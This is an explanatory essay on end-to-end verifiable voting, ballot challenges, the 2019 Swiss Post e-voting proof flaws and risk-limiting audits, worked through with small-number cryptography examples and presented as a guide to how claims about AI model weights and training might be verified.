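# End-to-end verifiable voting, election observers and risk-limiting audits: what their history predicts for verifying AI

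## What must an election prove, and to whom?

End-to-end verifiable voting lets voters check that the system recorded their own ballot correctly, and lets anyone check the count, without revealing how any individual voted. Cryptographers have designed such systems since the 1980s, but public elections at polling places have hardly used them. Officials there rely on paper ballots and on election observers from parties, domestic groups or international bodies, who watch and report on the voting and counting but don't run them. Some jurisdictions now also use risk-limiting audits, which check randomly drawn paper ballots. If the reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at least a stated chance of correcting it by leading to a full hand count.

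People who want to verify claims about AI face a choice much like the one these election officials faced, and cryptographers offer them similar tools. How the officials chose, and why, is some evidence about what AI developers, auditors and governments will do. To interpret that evidence, we first need to know what an election has to prove, and why the secret ballot makes proving it harder.

### The secret ballot

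*Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) traces the modern secret ballot to the Australian colonies in 1856. Until then each party could print its own ballot paper, whose size and style showed everyone present how a person was voting. The reform made all ballots identical and had voters mark them alone in a booth.

The secret ballot was meant to stop people from buying votes or extracting them by threats, and it can do that only if secrecy is compulsory. A voter who could prove how she voted could sell the proof, or her employer could demand it. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) calls a voting system receipt-free if a voter cannot prove how she voted even when she cooperates with someone who is paying or coercing her.

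Unlike a voter, a bank customer can check her statement, spot a payment she never made and show the bank the record of it. In *If I Can Shop and Bank Online, Why Can't I Vote Online?*, written for Verified Voting, a US group concerned with election technology, Jefferson (2014) points out that both sides of a large commercial transaction keep receipts and accounts, so a court can settle a dispute and the bank can usually reverse a fraudulent payment. Election officials know who voted and hold the ballots, but they must not know which ballot belongs to whom. If they learn a week later that an ineligible person voted, they cannot remove that person's ballot from the count. Jefferson knows of no other security problem in which people may freely tell others a fact about themselves but may not hold proof of it. The National Academies' *Securing the Vote* (2018), a report on US elections, finds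 that discrepancies are harder to detect in elections than in most other sectors because voters generally do not learn whether the system processed their votes correctly.

Elections also have less room for error than online commerce. According to Jefferson, banks and merchants routinely absorb losses on more than one in a hundred online transactions, whereas a US senator, a governor and a president all won by far less than one vote in a thousand within about a decade.

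Publishing a list of every voter's name and vote would solve the evidence problem, because anyone could add up the votes, but it would leave no privacy. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014), a pamphlet for officials and policymakers, starts from this design. Replacing names with pseudonyms helps only a little. A coercer can demand a voter's pseudonym, and a dishonest authority can give the same pseudonym to two people it expects to vote alike, so that both find "their" vote on the list when only one was recorded. Even a list of ballots without names can reveal how someone voted. If a ballot has many choices, a coercer can assign each voter a particular pattern and look for it among the published ballots. Bernhard and colleagues say this was once common in Sicily.

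### Correct, verifiable and believed

*Evidence-Based Elections* (2020) opens by pointing out that no way of counting votes is infallible, including hand counting. An announced result therefore settles little by itself, especially for the people who lost. In *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections*, Eldridge (2018) cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that an election must both choose a winner and convince the loser and the loser's supporters. Bernhard and colleagues base their requirements on the harshest case, in which nobody with a stake in the outcome has to trust anybody else, and voters, officials, manufacturers and outsiders are all potential adversaries.

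Much confusion about election security comes from failing to distinguish three properties of a result. A result is correct if a perfectly accurate count would produce the same winners. It is verifiable if the election left evidence from which people could discover a wrong outcome. It is believed if the public, especially the losing side, accepts it. A result can have one of these properties without another. For example, a paperless voting machine that happens to have no faults produces a correct result that nobody can verify, and a public that trusts its officials may believe a wrong result.

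A verifiable result can still be wrong if nobody checks it. Bernhard and colleagues call an election "verified" only if enough voters and observers carried out the checks, reported any failures and got the authorities to act on them. Whether good evidence persuades people who doubt a result is an empirical question that mathematics cannot settle.

### Three sources of evidence

The oldest source of evidence is observers, who watch to see that the ballot box is empty in the morning, that each eligible voter gets and deposits one paper, and that the counters read the papers properly. Everyone else has to trust that the observers were in the right places, understood what they saw and reported it honestly. Keeler and Smyth note that the assurance goes only as far as the observers' ability to monitor. Most voters, as Benaloh and colleagues remark, don't observe the process even under ideal conditions.

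Paper ballots give people something to examine after an election. A risk-limiting audit draws ballots at random and compares them with the reported result until the evidence for that result is strong enough or the auditors have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand, for example 5%. The public no longer has to trust the counting machines, but it still has to trust the chain of custody, meaning the documented control of the ballots from their creation until the audit. If ballots have been lost or substituted, the audit can give false confidence in the result. In the 2016 US presidential election, about three quarters of voters used systems that produced paper records, but according to Bernhard and colleagues, no state had adequate rules to ensure that officials preserved the paper. Benaloh and colleagues add that an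 audit may convince only those who watched it or who trust someone who did.

In an end-to-end verifiable election the evidence is public. Officials post the encrypted ballots and mathematical proofs on a bulletin board, a public list from which anyone can check the count. Nobody has to trust the officials, the machines or the observers to get the total right. Some trust remains, and it is easy to overlook:

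- Enough voters have to check their own ballots, and the machines must have no way of predicting which voters will.
- The checks need software. Voters can choose whose software to use or write their own, but most will in effect trust an expert.
- Poll workers have to follow unfamiliar procedures to the letter, or the evidence may fail to convince.
- Secrecy depends on the trustees, who each hold part of the key needed to decrypt the result. If enough of them collude they can read individual ballots.

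In 2014, Benaloh and colleagues knew of almost no experience with end-to-end verifiable systems in government elections, and of no large binding government election that had used one over the internet. Helios, an end-to-end verifiable internet voting system, had by then run numerous non-government elections. In 2023, *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues) still described the approach as piloted and not yet widely adopted for political elections. It is fair to say that public elections at polling places have made little use of these systems, but private elections have used them more often. In internet elections, a fully electronic vote leaves no paper for observers to watch or auditors to sample, and the National Academies report concludes that end-to-end methods seem necessary there, though not sufficient.

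### Software independence and evidence-based elections

Computerized voting made the question of trust more pressing. After the Help America Vote Act of 2002, US election offices widely deployed machines that recorded and counted votes in software and kept no paper record. An observer cannot tell by watching such a machine whether it counts correctly. Inspecting its program gives only limited assurance. According to the National Academies report, many layers of other software lie between a vote-counting program and the transistors that run it, and an attacker who controls any of them can substitute a false program at the moment of use.

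Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a way round the problem in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006). They call a voting system software independent if a bug or tampering in its software, even if nobody has noticed it, cannot change who wins without leaving a way to detect the change. In a paper of the same title, Rivest (2008) adds a test, under which a system is software dependent if an adversary who can secretly replace any of its software could change the outcome without fear of detection. His maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system", which he says can be followed by using paper records that voters can read before casting them, or by using cryptography. He calls a system strongly software independent if officials can also correct a detected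 error without rerunning the election, as they can by recounting reliable paper records.

The committee that develops US federal guidelines for voting equipment narrowly rejected the idea in December 2006, according to Benlog's *A Real Shame* (2006), a blog post from the following day. The committee had accepted it by 2007, but the requirement entered the adopted guidelines, which are voluntary, only with version 2.0 in February 2021. The process took more than fourteen years, even though the principle is one sentence long and the optical scanners that most US voters were already using could satisfy it.

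Software independence is also a weaker property than it sounds. Jamroga and colleagues, who rewrite the definition in formal logic, observe that a system that rejected every result would satisfy the original wording, because it doesn't rule out false alarms. They also describe an audit that compares one randomly chosen paper ballot with its scan. If altered software has changed 2% of the scans, the audit has a 2% chance of detecting the change. The system meets the definition because detection is possible, but relying on it would be reckless. Rivest wanted detection to be likely, but he assumed voters would be alert. Jamroga and colleagues cite considerable evidence that voters rarely check what a machine prints for them.

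Philip Stark, a statistician, and David Wagner, a computer scientist, proposed evidence-based elections in 2012 to address this gap between possible and actual checking. They argued that officials should find the right winners and give the public convincing evidence that they did, or admit that they cannot. First, a compliance audit examines custody logs, seals, registration records and the number of ballots issued and returned to establish whether the paper is complete and intact. A risk-limiting audit then tests the outcome against that paper. If the compliance audit fails, no sample of the ballots can confirm the outcome, even if the sample matches the reported result. Admitting failure would be uncomfortable for officials, who would have to say publicly that they do not know who won.

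None of this settles who does the checking, as Jamroga and colleagues show with an invented election. Voters mark paper ballots, a scanner counts them, and one official counts the same paper in private. She compares the totals and announces the result if they agree. The arrangement is software independent, because altered software that changed the result would produce a mismatch. But she could announce any result she liked and no voter could tell. She is a trusted intermediary, meaning a person or body that sees confidential material and reports a conclusion others must take on trust. The alternative is a proof that strangers can check without relying on whoever produced it. Such a proof minimises the trust required but, as the list above shows, does not eliminate it.

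### Encryption, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Three cryptographic tools make proofs of that kind possible, and all three recur in proposals for verifying AI.

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Keeler and Smyth use small numbers to work through an example of ElGamal, the encryption scheme Helios uses. In all the arithmetic, they keep only the remainder after division by 23.

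1. The key holder picks the private key 6 and publishes 5⁶, which is 8.
2. A voter who wants candidate 2 picks a random number, say 3. She posts the pair 5³ = 10 and 5² × 8³ = 12.
3. The key holder computes 10⁶ = 6, which is the same value as the voter's 8³, and divides 12 by it. The answer is 2, which equals 5², so the vote was for candidate 2.

Without the random number, everyone who chose candidate 2 would post the same encrypted vote, and a snoop could learn how they voted by encrypting each candidate's number and comparing the results. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. They can also split the private key among trustees, for instance so that decryption requires any three of the five.

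A commitment is a published value that prevents the owner of hidden data from later changing the data unnoticed, much like a sealed envelope left in public view. In a common digital version, the owner joins the data to a long random number, runs both through a hash function and publishes the resulting string. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. When the owner later reveals the data and the random number, anyone can repeat the procedure and compare the strings. A match shows that the data have not changed since the owner committed to them, but not that they were true.

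A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The standard classroom example involves a colour-blind man with two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. A friend wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is which. He puts the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red.

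A person who questions a prover live cannot pass on his conviction to anyone else, because a third person may suspect that the two of them rehearsed the exchange. An election needs proofs that also convince people who did not ask the questions. Designers therefore replace the questioner with a hash function, which computes the challenges from the prover's published commitments. The prover cannot steer these challenges, and anyone can check the written record afterwards. In an election, such a proof can show that an encrypted ballot contains one vote for a candidate and not fifty, or that the announced total matches the encrypted ballots. It cannot show that the machine encrypted the voter's actual choice, which only she knows, so she needs a separate way to check that.

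### Why the comparison with AI arises

AI developers also hold material that outsiders have reason to check but usually cannot see. A model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Training records can contain personal data and trade secrets. Yet a government may want to know whether a developer used more computing power than it declared, and a customer may want to know whether the model she is using is the one that evaluators tested. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, inspect the material and report a conclusion, but outsiders must then trust the auditor, as voters must trust the official who counts in private. Alternatively, the developer can publish commitments to the weights and records, together with zero-knowledge proofs about them, which outsiders can check themselves.

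Ballot secrecy is stricter than a developer's secrecy about its weights. A voter may not waive it, and nobody may see which ballot she cast, whereas a developer can show its weights to anyone it likes. An intermediary with full access to the weights is therefore at least possible, and to that extent a proof is less needed than it was in elections. But elections have a simple physical substitute for a proof. Once paper ballots are mixed in a box, nobody can tell who cast which, and anyone the officials admit can recount them. A training run leaves only digital records, which the developer holds.

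## How does end-to-end verifiable voting work?

In an end-to-end verifiable election, a vote passes through three stages, each with its own check. "Cast as intended" means that the encrypted ballot contains the voter's choice. "Recorded as cast" means that this ballot reached the bulletin board unaltered, and "tallied as recorded" means that the announced total matches the ballots on the board. Shen (2008), a master's thesis on one such system, makes the same division in slightly different words. Only the voter knows what she intended, so the cast-as-intended check requires her participation. She can give her receipt to a friend to check the recording, and anyone can check the tally.

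Helios and ElectionGuard do this in much the same way. ElectionGuard is a set of free software tools that Microsoft began developing in 2018 so that makers of voting equipment could add verification to their products. Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues (2024), in *ElectionGuard*, trace its cryptography to two voting protocols, from 1985 and 1997, that Helios also draws on. They prefer to run ElectionGuard alongside the ordinary count to produce a separate total that outsiders can check.

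### Encrypting a ballot

Suppose Maria votes for the second of four candidates. ElectionGuard's *Structure and Processes* writes such a ballot as 0, 1, 0, 0. The voting machine encrypts each number separately, using a public key that the trustees created before the election.

An example with one candidate and three voters shows the arithmetic. As in the earlier ElGamal example, every result is the remainder after division by 23. Here the base is 2 and the private key is 3, so the public key is 2³ = 8. A vote v is 1 for the candidate and 0 otherwise. To encrypt it, the machine picks a random number r and computes 2ʳ and 2ᵛ × 8ʳ. This version is called exponential ElGamal because the vote is in the exponent.

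| Voter | Vote | Random number | Encrypted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 | 2 | (4, 13) |
| Second voter | 0 | 4 | (16, 2) |
| Third voter | 1 | 3 | (8, 12) |

Maria and the third voter made the same choice, but their encrypted votes don't show it. ElectionGuard replaces 23 with a prime number of more than 1,200 digits. It also encodes the vote as a power of the public key rather than of the base, which makes the proofs slightly faster to compute.

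Encryption would also hide cheating by a machine that entered 50 or −1 instead of 1. Each encrypted number therefore comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the number is either 0 or 1.

The proof relies on the fact that anyone who can choose the challenge in a zero-knowledge proof can fake that proof, by working backwards from the challenge to commitments that fit it. For a vote of 1, the machine prepares a genuine proof of "this is 1" and a fake proof of "this is 0", choosing its own challenge for the fake. A hash function then computes an overall challenge from all the commitments, and the challenges in the two proofs must add up to it. Because the machine has already fixed the fake proof's challenge, it cannot control the other one, so the other proof has to be genuine. Someone checking the ballot sees two proofs that both pass and can't tell which one is fake. If the encrypted number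 were 50, both proofs would have to be fakes, and their challenges would almost certainly not add up to the overall challenge.

Maria could still have voted for all four candidates. To rule that out, the machine also proves that her four numbers add up to no more than the limit for the contest, in this case one.

### The ballot challenge

If Maria picked the second candidate and the machine encrypted 0, 0, 1, 0, all these proofs would still pass. She can't decrypt the ballot to check, because that takes the trustees' key.

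Benaloh (2007), in *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing*, sets out a way for her to test the machine, which ElectionGuard also uses:

1. Maria makes her choices. The machine encrypts them and prints a confirmation code, which is a hash of the encrypted ballot. The code commits the machine to that ballot.
2. The machine asks her whether she wants to cast it.
3. If she says yes, the machine erases the random numbers it used, and she takes the code home.
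4. If she says no, she has made a ballot challenge. The machine must reveal the random numbers, and with them anyone can repeat the encryption and compare the codes. The opened ballot no longer hides a vote, so it cannot count, and Maria starts again with a new one.

In the small example, a machine that claims to have encrypted a vote of 1 with the random number 2 should have produced (4, 13). If it had secretly encrypted a 0 instead, it would have produced (4, 18), and no random number makes that pair an encryption of 1.

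The machine has to commit to its encryption of Maria's ballot before it receives any information about whether she will challenge it. Benaloh and colleagues report that some users of ElectionGuard wanted voters to announce challenges in advance, or wanted to drop the challenge altogether. With advance notice, malicious software could encrypt the challenged ballots correctly and alter the rest. For the same reason, the machine must not be able to identify the voter. Benaloh describes a corrupt poll worker who hands out two kinds of card, one of which signals to the machine that the voter seems unlikely to challenge.

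The check works even if most voters ignore it. If compromised machines alter n ballots, and each has an independent probability p of being challenged, the probability that none of them is challenged is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 altered ballots and a 1% challenge rate, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The probability doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, which is why Benaloh thinks a 1% challenge rate is ample when 100 million people vote. Anyone who altered enough ballots to change the result of an election that large would almost certainly have at least one of them challenged.

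A small election is less safe. If a council seat is decided by 99 votes, switching 50 ballots is enough to change the winner, and at a 1% challenge rate all 50 would go undetected about 61% of the time. The protection also disappears quickly as challenges become rarer. If one voter in a thousand challenges, 300 altered ballots have a 74% chance of going undetected, and if one in ten thousand does, the chance is 97%. With no challenges at all, there is no reason to have any faith in the tally, as Benaloh acknowledges. A challenge also doesn't help if the voter leaves without comparing the codes.

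Voters rarely check even a printed paper, so Benaloh would let observers, officials and anyone else interested make challenges too. By the same formula, if machines alter 1% of ballots, 300 unpredictable challenges have only about a 5% chance of missing every altered ballot.

A failed challenge raises a problem of dispute resolution. Suppose Maria says she chose the second candidate, but the opened ballot shows the third. The machine may have altered her vote, she may have touched the wrong part of the screen, or she may be lying, and poll workers can't tell which. One solution, from Benaloh and colleagues, is to encrypt every possible choice on a ballot before any voter receives it. Anyone can then open a spare ballot and check whether its codes match the candidates, without relying on a voter's account of what she pressed.

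Challenges can also help a coercer. Suppose he tells Maria to encrypt a vote for his candidate and to cast it if the confirmation code is odd. If the code is even, she must open that ballot and cast a second one for the same candidate. If she encrypts her own choice first and gets an even code, she cannot open the ballot without exposing herself. She can try to make a ballot for his candidate and pass it off as the first, but that fails if the new code is odd. Benaloh puts her risk of exposure at 25%, which is probably enough to make most people comply. Benaloh's remedy is for the printer to hide the code until she has decided whether to cast the ballot, so that her decision cannot depend on the code.

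### Recording and adding the votes

After the election, Maria looks for her confirmation code on the bulletin board, usually an ordinary web page, which ElectionGuard calls the election record. If someone changed her encrypted ballot after she cast it, the ballot would no longer produce her code. ElectionGuard can also chain the codes by using each ballot's code to help calculate the next one from the same machine. Altering Maria's ballot would then change every later code in the chain, so anyone who voted after her on that machine could discover the alteration even if she never looked.

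The officials now have to add the votes without opening them. They multiply all the first values together and all the second values together:

4 × 16 × 8 = 512, which leaves 6.

13 × 2 × 12 = 312, which leaves 13.

The result, (6, 13), is an encryption of the total. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the three votes have become 2¹⁺⁰⁺¹, and the three random numbers have added up to 9. To decrypt the total, the holder of the private key computes 6³ = 9 and divides 13 by 9. In this arithmetic the answer is 4, because 4 × 9 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Since 4 is 2², the candidate has two votes. Nobody has decrypted an individual ballot, and anyone with a copy of the board can repeat the multiplication.

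In practice, ElectionGuard's trustees share the private key, and a chosen minimum number of them can decrypt. If there are three trustees and any two are enough, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. The line 3 + 5x, for example, gives a key of 3. The trustees at x = 1, 2 and 3 get the shares 8, 2 and 7, because exponents start again at 0 after reaching 10 (2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1). Two points fix a line, so any two trustees know enough to find the key, but a single share is compatible with every possible key.

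The trustees can use the key without reconstructing it. The first computes 6⁸ = 18 and the second computes 6² = 13. Squaring 18 and dividing by 13 gives 9, the same value the full key gave. In ElectionGuard, each trustee contributes a secret line, or a curve if the minimum is higher than two. The shares come from the sum of them all, so nobody sees the whole key. If the minimum is low, a few curious trustees can read ballots, but if every trustee has to take part, one lost key can make the result impossible to decrypt, as happened in a Helios election in 2025.

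The trustees could still announce a false total, so they must prove that they decrypted correctly. In the example they have to show that the secret power which turns 2 into the public key 8 also turns 6 into 9:

1. They pick a random number, say 6, and publish 2⁶ = 18 and 6⁶ = 12 as commitments.
2. A hash function computes a challenge from the public values and the commitments. Suppose it is 4.
3. They publish the response 6 − 4 × 3 = −6, which equals 5 when exponents repeat every 11.
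4. Anyone can confirm that 2⁵ × 8⁴ = 18 and that 6⁵ × 9⁴ = 12.

The random number prevents the response from revealing the key. If the trustees had claimed any value other than 9, the last step would work for at most one challenge in eleven. ElectionGuard uses so many possible challenges that trustees have practically no chance of guessing the right one. Benaloh and colleagues conclude that even if every trustee conspired with the election administrator, they could not fake the evidence for a tally.

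Adding up encrypted votes works when each voter's choices go straight into a total. It usually doesn't work when voters rank the candidates and officials eliminate candidates round by round, because the officials then need to see whole ballots. In those elections, a series of servers can shuffle the encrypted ballots before anyone decrypts them. Each server also re-encrypts every ballot, which changes its appearance but not the vote inside, so that nobody can match the ballots that come out with those that went in.

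A dishonest server could replace some ballots while shuffling, so it also has to supply a proof. Educated Guesswork's *How to securely vote for (or against) Elon Musk* explains one method. The server publishes its output together with a "shadow" shuffle of the same ballots. A challenge then determines whether the server must reveal how the input maps to the shadow or how the shadow maps to the output. The server never reveals both, so each ballot's full path stays secret. If the server replaced a ballot, at least one of the mappings must fail, and the challenge has at least an even chance of exposing it. With 80 to 100 shadows, a cheating server has practically no chance of passing.

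### Scantegrity II and invisible ink

*Scantegrity II* (Chaum, Carback and colleagues, 2009) provides similar checks with paper ballots that an ordinary optical scanner can read. The voter fills in the oval beside her candidate with a special pen, whose ink darkens the oval and makes a short confirmation code appear inside it. Officials have printed a different random code for every candidate on every ballot. If the voter wants to check her vote, she can copy the code onto a slip at the bottom of the ballot. After several minutes the code darkens too, so people can no longer read it on the ballot. The ballot normally keeps a serial number that only machines can easily read, and, as with any paper ballot, distinctive marks or fingerprints could still identify the voter.

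After the voter casts her ballot, a poll worker detaches the slip and uses another pen to reveal its serial numbers. She can later look up her ballot online to check whether the site shows her code. Nobody else can tell from the code how she voted, because the link between codes and candidates stays hidden unless the officials who share the key collude.

The check that ballots are cast as intended takes place before anyone marks the paper. A voter or authorised observer picks a ballot from the pile and has officials reveal all its codes and the candidates they stand for. Officials committed to the codes beforehand, so they cannot change them to match the printed ballot. If the codes and candidates don't match what the ballot shows, the printing was wrong or dishonest. Nobody may vote with a ballot checked this way, just as nobody may cast an electronic ballot after challenging it.

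To prove the tally, officials turn the posted codes into a total using several sets of hidden records that they committed to in advance. Auditors then demand to see parts of the processing that officials could not predict. The chance that a false count goes undetected falls exponentially with the number of sets auditors check. Unlike the chance given by the ballot-challenge formula, it does not depend on how many votes someone changed.

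Invisible ink also makes disputes easier to settle. In the first version of Scantegrity every code was visible, so a voter could copy down the code for a candidate she hadn't chosen and complain that the website was wrong. Officials then needed a tedious procedure to answer her. In Scantegrity II she can read only the codes she has marked, and she gets the serial numbers only after casting her ballot. If she reports a valid code that the site does not show, that is good evidence of an error, because she is very unlikely to have guessed the code.

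The paper ballots remain available for a hand recount, but the cryptographic check does not depend on their chain of custody after voting. However, if a voter leaves a contest blank, no code records that choice, and someone could fill in an oval later. Chaum and colleagues therefore prefer to make every voter choose a candidate or "none of the above". Where the rules allow blanks, officials must guard the cast ballots.

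### What voters still have to trust

None of the proofs described so far shows that an eligible person cast each ballot. Benaloh and colleagues rely on the voter roll and the list of people who voted for this. That list is a public record in the United States and many other countries. Anyone can compare the number of names on the list with the number of ballots, look for invented people, or ask someone listed whether she voted. Observers at a polling place can also count the people who come in. Where the list is secret, outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether insiders added ballots.

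Ballot secrecy depends on the trustees, who must confirm that they are decrypting a total, because a dishonest administrator could give them a single voter's ballot instead. Even careful trustees can't protect a voter from a hidden camera or from the machine that encrypts her vote, which could leak the random numbers it uses. Keeler and Smyth note that a quantum computer could break ElGamal encryption, so anyone who keeps a copy of the bulletin board might be able to read its ballots decades later.

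Everyone also has to see the same board. Otherwise an administrator could show Maria a version with her ballot and the public a version without it. If the administrator digitally signs the record, two different signed versions prove misconduct, but somebody has to obtain both and compare them. Benaloh and colleagues suggest that candidates republish the record through their own channels. They see little use for a public blockchain, since voters only need to identify records from one known authority.

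The check on recording also depends on voters taking part. If officials alter ballots after voters have cast them, the formula for challenges applies again, with p as the share of voters who look up their codes. Chaining the codes makes detection more likely, because voters later in the chain can also detect the change.

Finally, the software that verifies the proofs has to be correct. Voters who suspect the election administrator gain nothing by running the administrator's own program. Benaloh and colleagues kept their mathematics simple so that students in a first programming course could write a verifier, and the project's website links to six independent ones. Using several programs protects against a bug in one of them, but not against a faulty specification that they all follow, which is roughly what happened in Switzerland.

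### The false proofs of 2019

Voters in four Swiss cantons had used an internet voting system from Swiss Post and the software company Scytl since 2016. In 2018 the companies proposed a new version that could serve a canton's entire electorate, and Swiss rules required public access to its source code. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, is the fullest account of what outside researchers found in it. The paper shows several ways to manipulate votes while every formal check still passes.

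The system used four servers to shuffle and decrypt the votes. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found the first flaw in the proof of shuffling and explained it in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*. The proof relied on commitments that bind their owner only if nobody knows how certain public numbers are related.

A small example, again modulo 23, shows why this matters. Suppose a commitment to a vote v is 2ʳ × 9ᵛ, where r is random. A vote of 1 with r = 4 gives 6. Someone who knows that 9 is 2⁵ can also open this 6 as a vote of 0 with r = 9, because 2⁹ also gives 6. Nobody can feasibly discover such a relation when the numbers are very large, but the Swiss program chose the secret exponents first and computed its public numbers from them. Any server that kept the exponents could replace votes and still produce a valid proof. Haines and colleagues point out that no change to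 the audit could have detected this, because the fault lay in how the program generated the numbers. The auditors needed evidence that the numbers were safe, which the system did not provide.

One version of the attack required the random numbers that voters' computers had used for encryption, which an attacker could get by infecting those computers or exploiting a weak random number generator. Another version did not need those random numbers but worked only if somebody had rigged the election's public numbers in advance, and it limited which candidates could gain or lose votes.

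*How not to prove your election outcome* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) describes a flaw in the proof of decryption that emerged later in March. The hash that computes the challenge has to cover the whole statement being proved, but the Swiss program left out the first half of the encrypted vote. A cheater could therefore compute the challenge first and then look for an encrypted vote that made a false decryption pass.

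In the decryption proof above, where the public key is 8, a cheat could falsely claim that the secret power turns some number into 4. He publishes 18 and 13 as commitments, and the hash gives the challenge 7. His response is 6 − 7 × 3, which comes to 7 because exponents repeat every 11. He chooses the number, 12, only after computing this response. Both checks pass, since 2⁷ × 8⁷ = 18 and 12⁷ × 4⁷ = 13, but the secret power actually turns 12 into 3.

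In the Swiss system, a false decryption would almost certainly have turned a valid vote into nonsense, so a cheating server could cancel selected votes but not change them to a different choice. To do this, it also needed the random numbers used to encrypt those votes. The cancelled votes would have looked odd to a person reading the records, but the audit specification only required checking that they were invalid, so they would have passed.

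The same omission affected voters' own checks. Each Swiss voter received a sheet by post with a secret code for every option, and the website returned the codes for the options she had chosen. In a follow-up, *Addendum to How not to prove your election outcome*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague show that a corrupted voting program could submit a meaningless vote with a fake proof and still get back the codes the voter expected, so she would have had every reason to think her vote was safe.

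Scytl had a formal security proof for the protocol. Haines and colleagues write that the proof may well have contained no error, but that it assumed the shuffle was sound. They found no sign that anyone had planted the flaws, which looked like the work of well-meaning programmers who had not fully understood the cryptography. They also warn that the same misuse of zero-knowledge proofs could affect systems outside voting. One of the weaknesses was already in the version that Swiss cantons had used in binding votes, and another was in a system used for a state election in New South Wales.

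Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system* reported that the Federal Chancellery, which oversees Swiss elections, would review how it certified and approved such systems. Swiss Post announced in July 2019 that it would stop using its old system. Geneva withdrew its own system that summer, leaving Switzerland without internet voting, according to the Federal Chancellery. Haines and colleagues understood that Swiss Post and Scytl had started generating the commitment numbers with a public standard method, so others can check that nobody chose numbers with a hidden relation. The fix for the decryption flaw was to include all the relevant data in the hash.

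The larger changes were in who examines the system. Swiss Post published the protocol for its new system in January 2021 and the source code later that year. It also releases its verification software under an open-source licence and has paid outsiders to find bugs. An ordinance from the Federal Chancellery (2022) requires independent bodies, which the Chancellery commissions, to examine the protocol, the software and how the operator runs them. The cantons of Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau have since resumed trials (Federal Chancellery, *Catalogue of measures by the Confederation and cantons*, 2023).

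Haenni, Koenig and Locher (2026), in *Examination of the Swiss Post Internet Voting System*, logged 27 new issues between June and December 2025, and another 62 from the previous year were still waiting for a planned fix. Not all of these issues are security flaws; one of the new ones suggests simplifying a few lines of pseudocode. But some of the improvements the Chancellery wants have proved so hard to build into the existing protocol that Swiss Post is replacing it with a completely redesigned one, announced for 2026 or 2027.

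## How does a risk-limiting audit work, and who uses one?

Officials who count paper ballots by machine can check the result without any cryptography, by having people look at some of the paper. Philip Stark, the statistician who later helped formulate evidence-based elections, introduced the risk-limiting audit in 2007. It comes in several versions, but the main steps are the same:

1. Officials store the ballots securely and record who handles them.
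2. They publish a ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots each box or batch contains. In an example from *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012), three batches hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots.
3. At a public event, people produce a random number, the seed. Colorado officials do this with 20 rolls of ten-sided dice. A published program then turns the seed into a long series of numbers, and anyone can run it to check the series.
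4. Auditors fetch the ballots that match the numbers and read them by eye. In the example, 254 means the 24th ballot in the second batch.
5. If the sample is strong enough evidence that the reported winner won, they stop. If not, they draw more ballots, and if the evidence never becomes strong enough they count every ballot by hand. The hand count then replaces the reported result.

Officials have to fix the order of the ballots before anyone knows the seed. Otherwise, as *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) warns, a cheat could arrange the stacks so that the sample agreed with a dishonest result. For the same reason, a voting machine has to commit to an encrypted ballot before it receives a challenge. A risk-limiting audit still needs observers. Anyone can later work out which ballots the auditors should have drawn, but only people who watched the audit can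 confirm that the auditors examined those ballots.

Compiling the manifest can be most of the work in an audit. Auditors can't copy the batch sizes from the scanners, because they would then be trusting the software they are supposed to check, and errors about as large as the winning margin can invalidate the risk limit. Instead, they usually count the ballots in every batch by hand. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, estimate that in large US states this takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time when the margin is moderate. They suggest weighing or measuring the stacks to get rough sizes, then hand-counting a random selection of batches to test the scanners' more precise figures. In their model of California with a three-point margin, this makes the most efficient kind of audit about 438 times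 faster. Election offices have yet to show how much time it would save in practice.

### What the risk limit promises

If the risk limit is 5% and an accurate hand count of the paper ballots would show that the reported winner lost, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects the result. If an accurate hand count would confirm the reported winner, the audit cannot change the outcome, because only a full hand count can do that.

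Lindeman and Stark warn against reading a 5% risk limit as a 5% chance that the final result is wrong. That chance also depends on how often the machines pick the wrong winner, which nobody knows. In an example from Bernhard and colleagues, officials roll a 20-sided die after every election, do nothing if it shows a 1, and otherwise count all the ballots by hand. This is a valid risk-limiting audit with a 5% risk limit, even though nobody learns anything about the election when the die shows a 1.

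A risk-limiting audit can correctly confirm the winner of an election even if the machines miscounted thousands of votes, because it doesn't confirm the exact vote totals. It also gives no assurance about contests that officials chose not to audit.

### Ballot polling with BRAVO

The best-known method of ballot polling is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) designed for voting equipment that reports only totals. Auditors draw ballots at random and check whether the sample favours the reported winner strongly enough.

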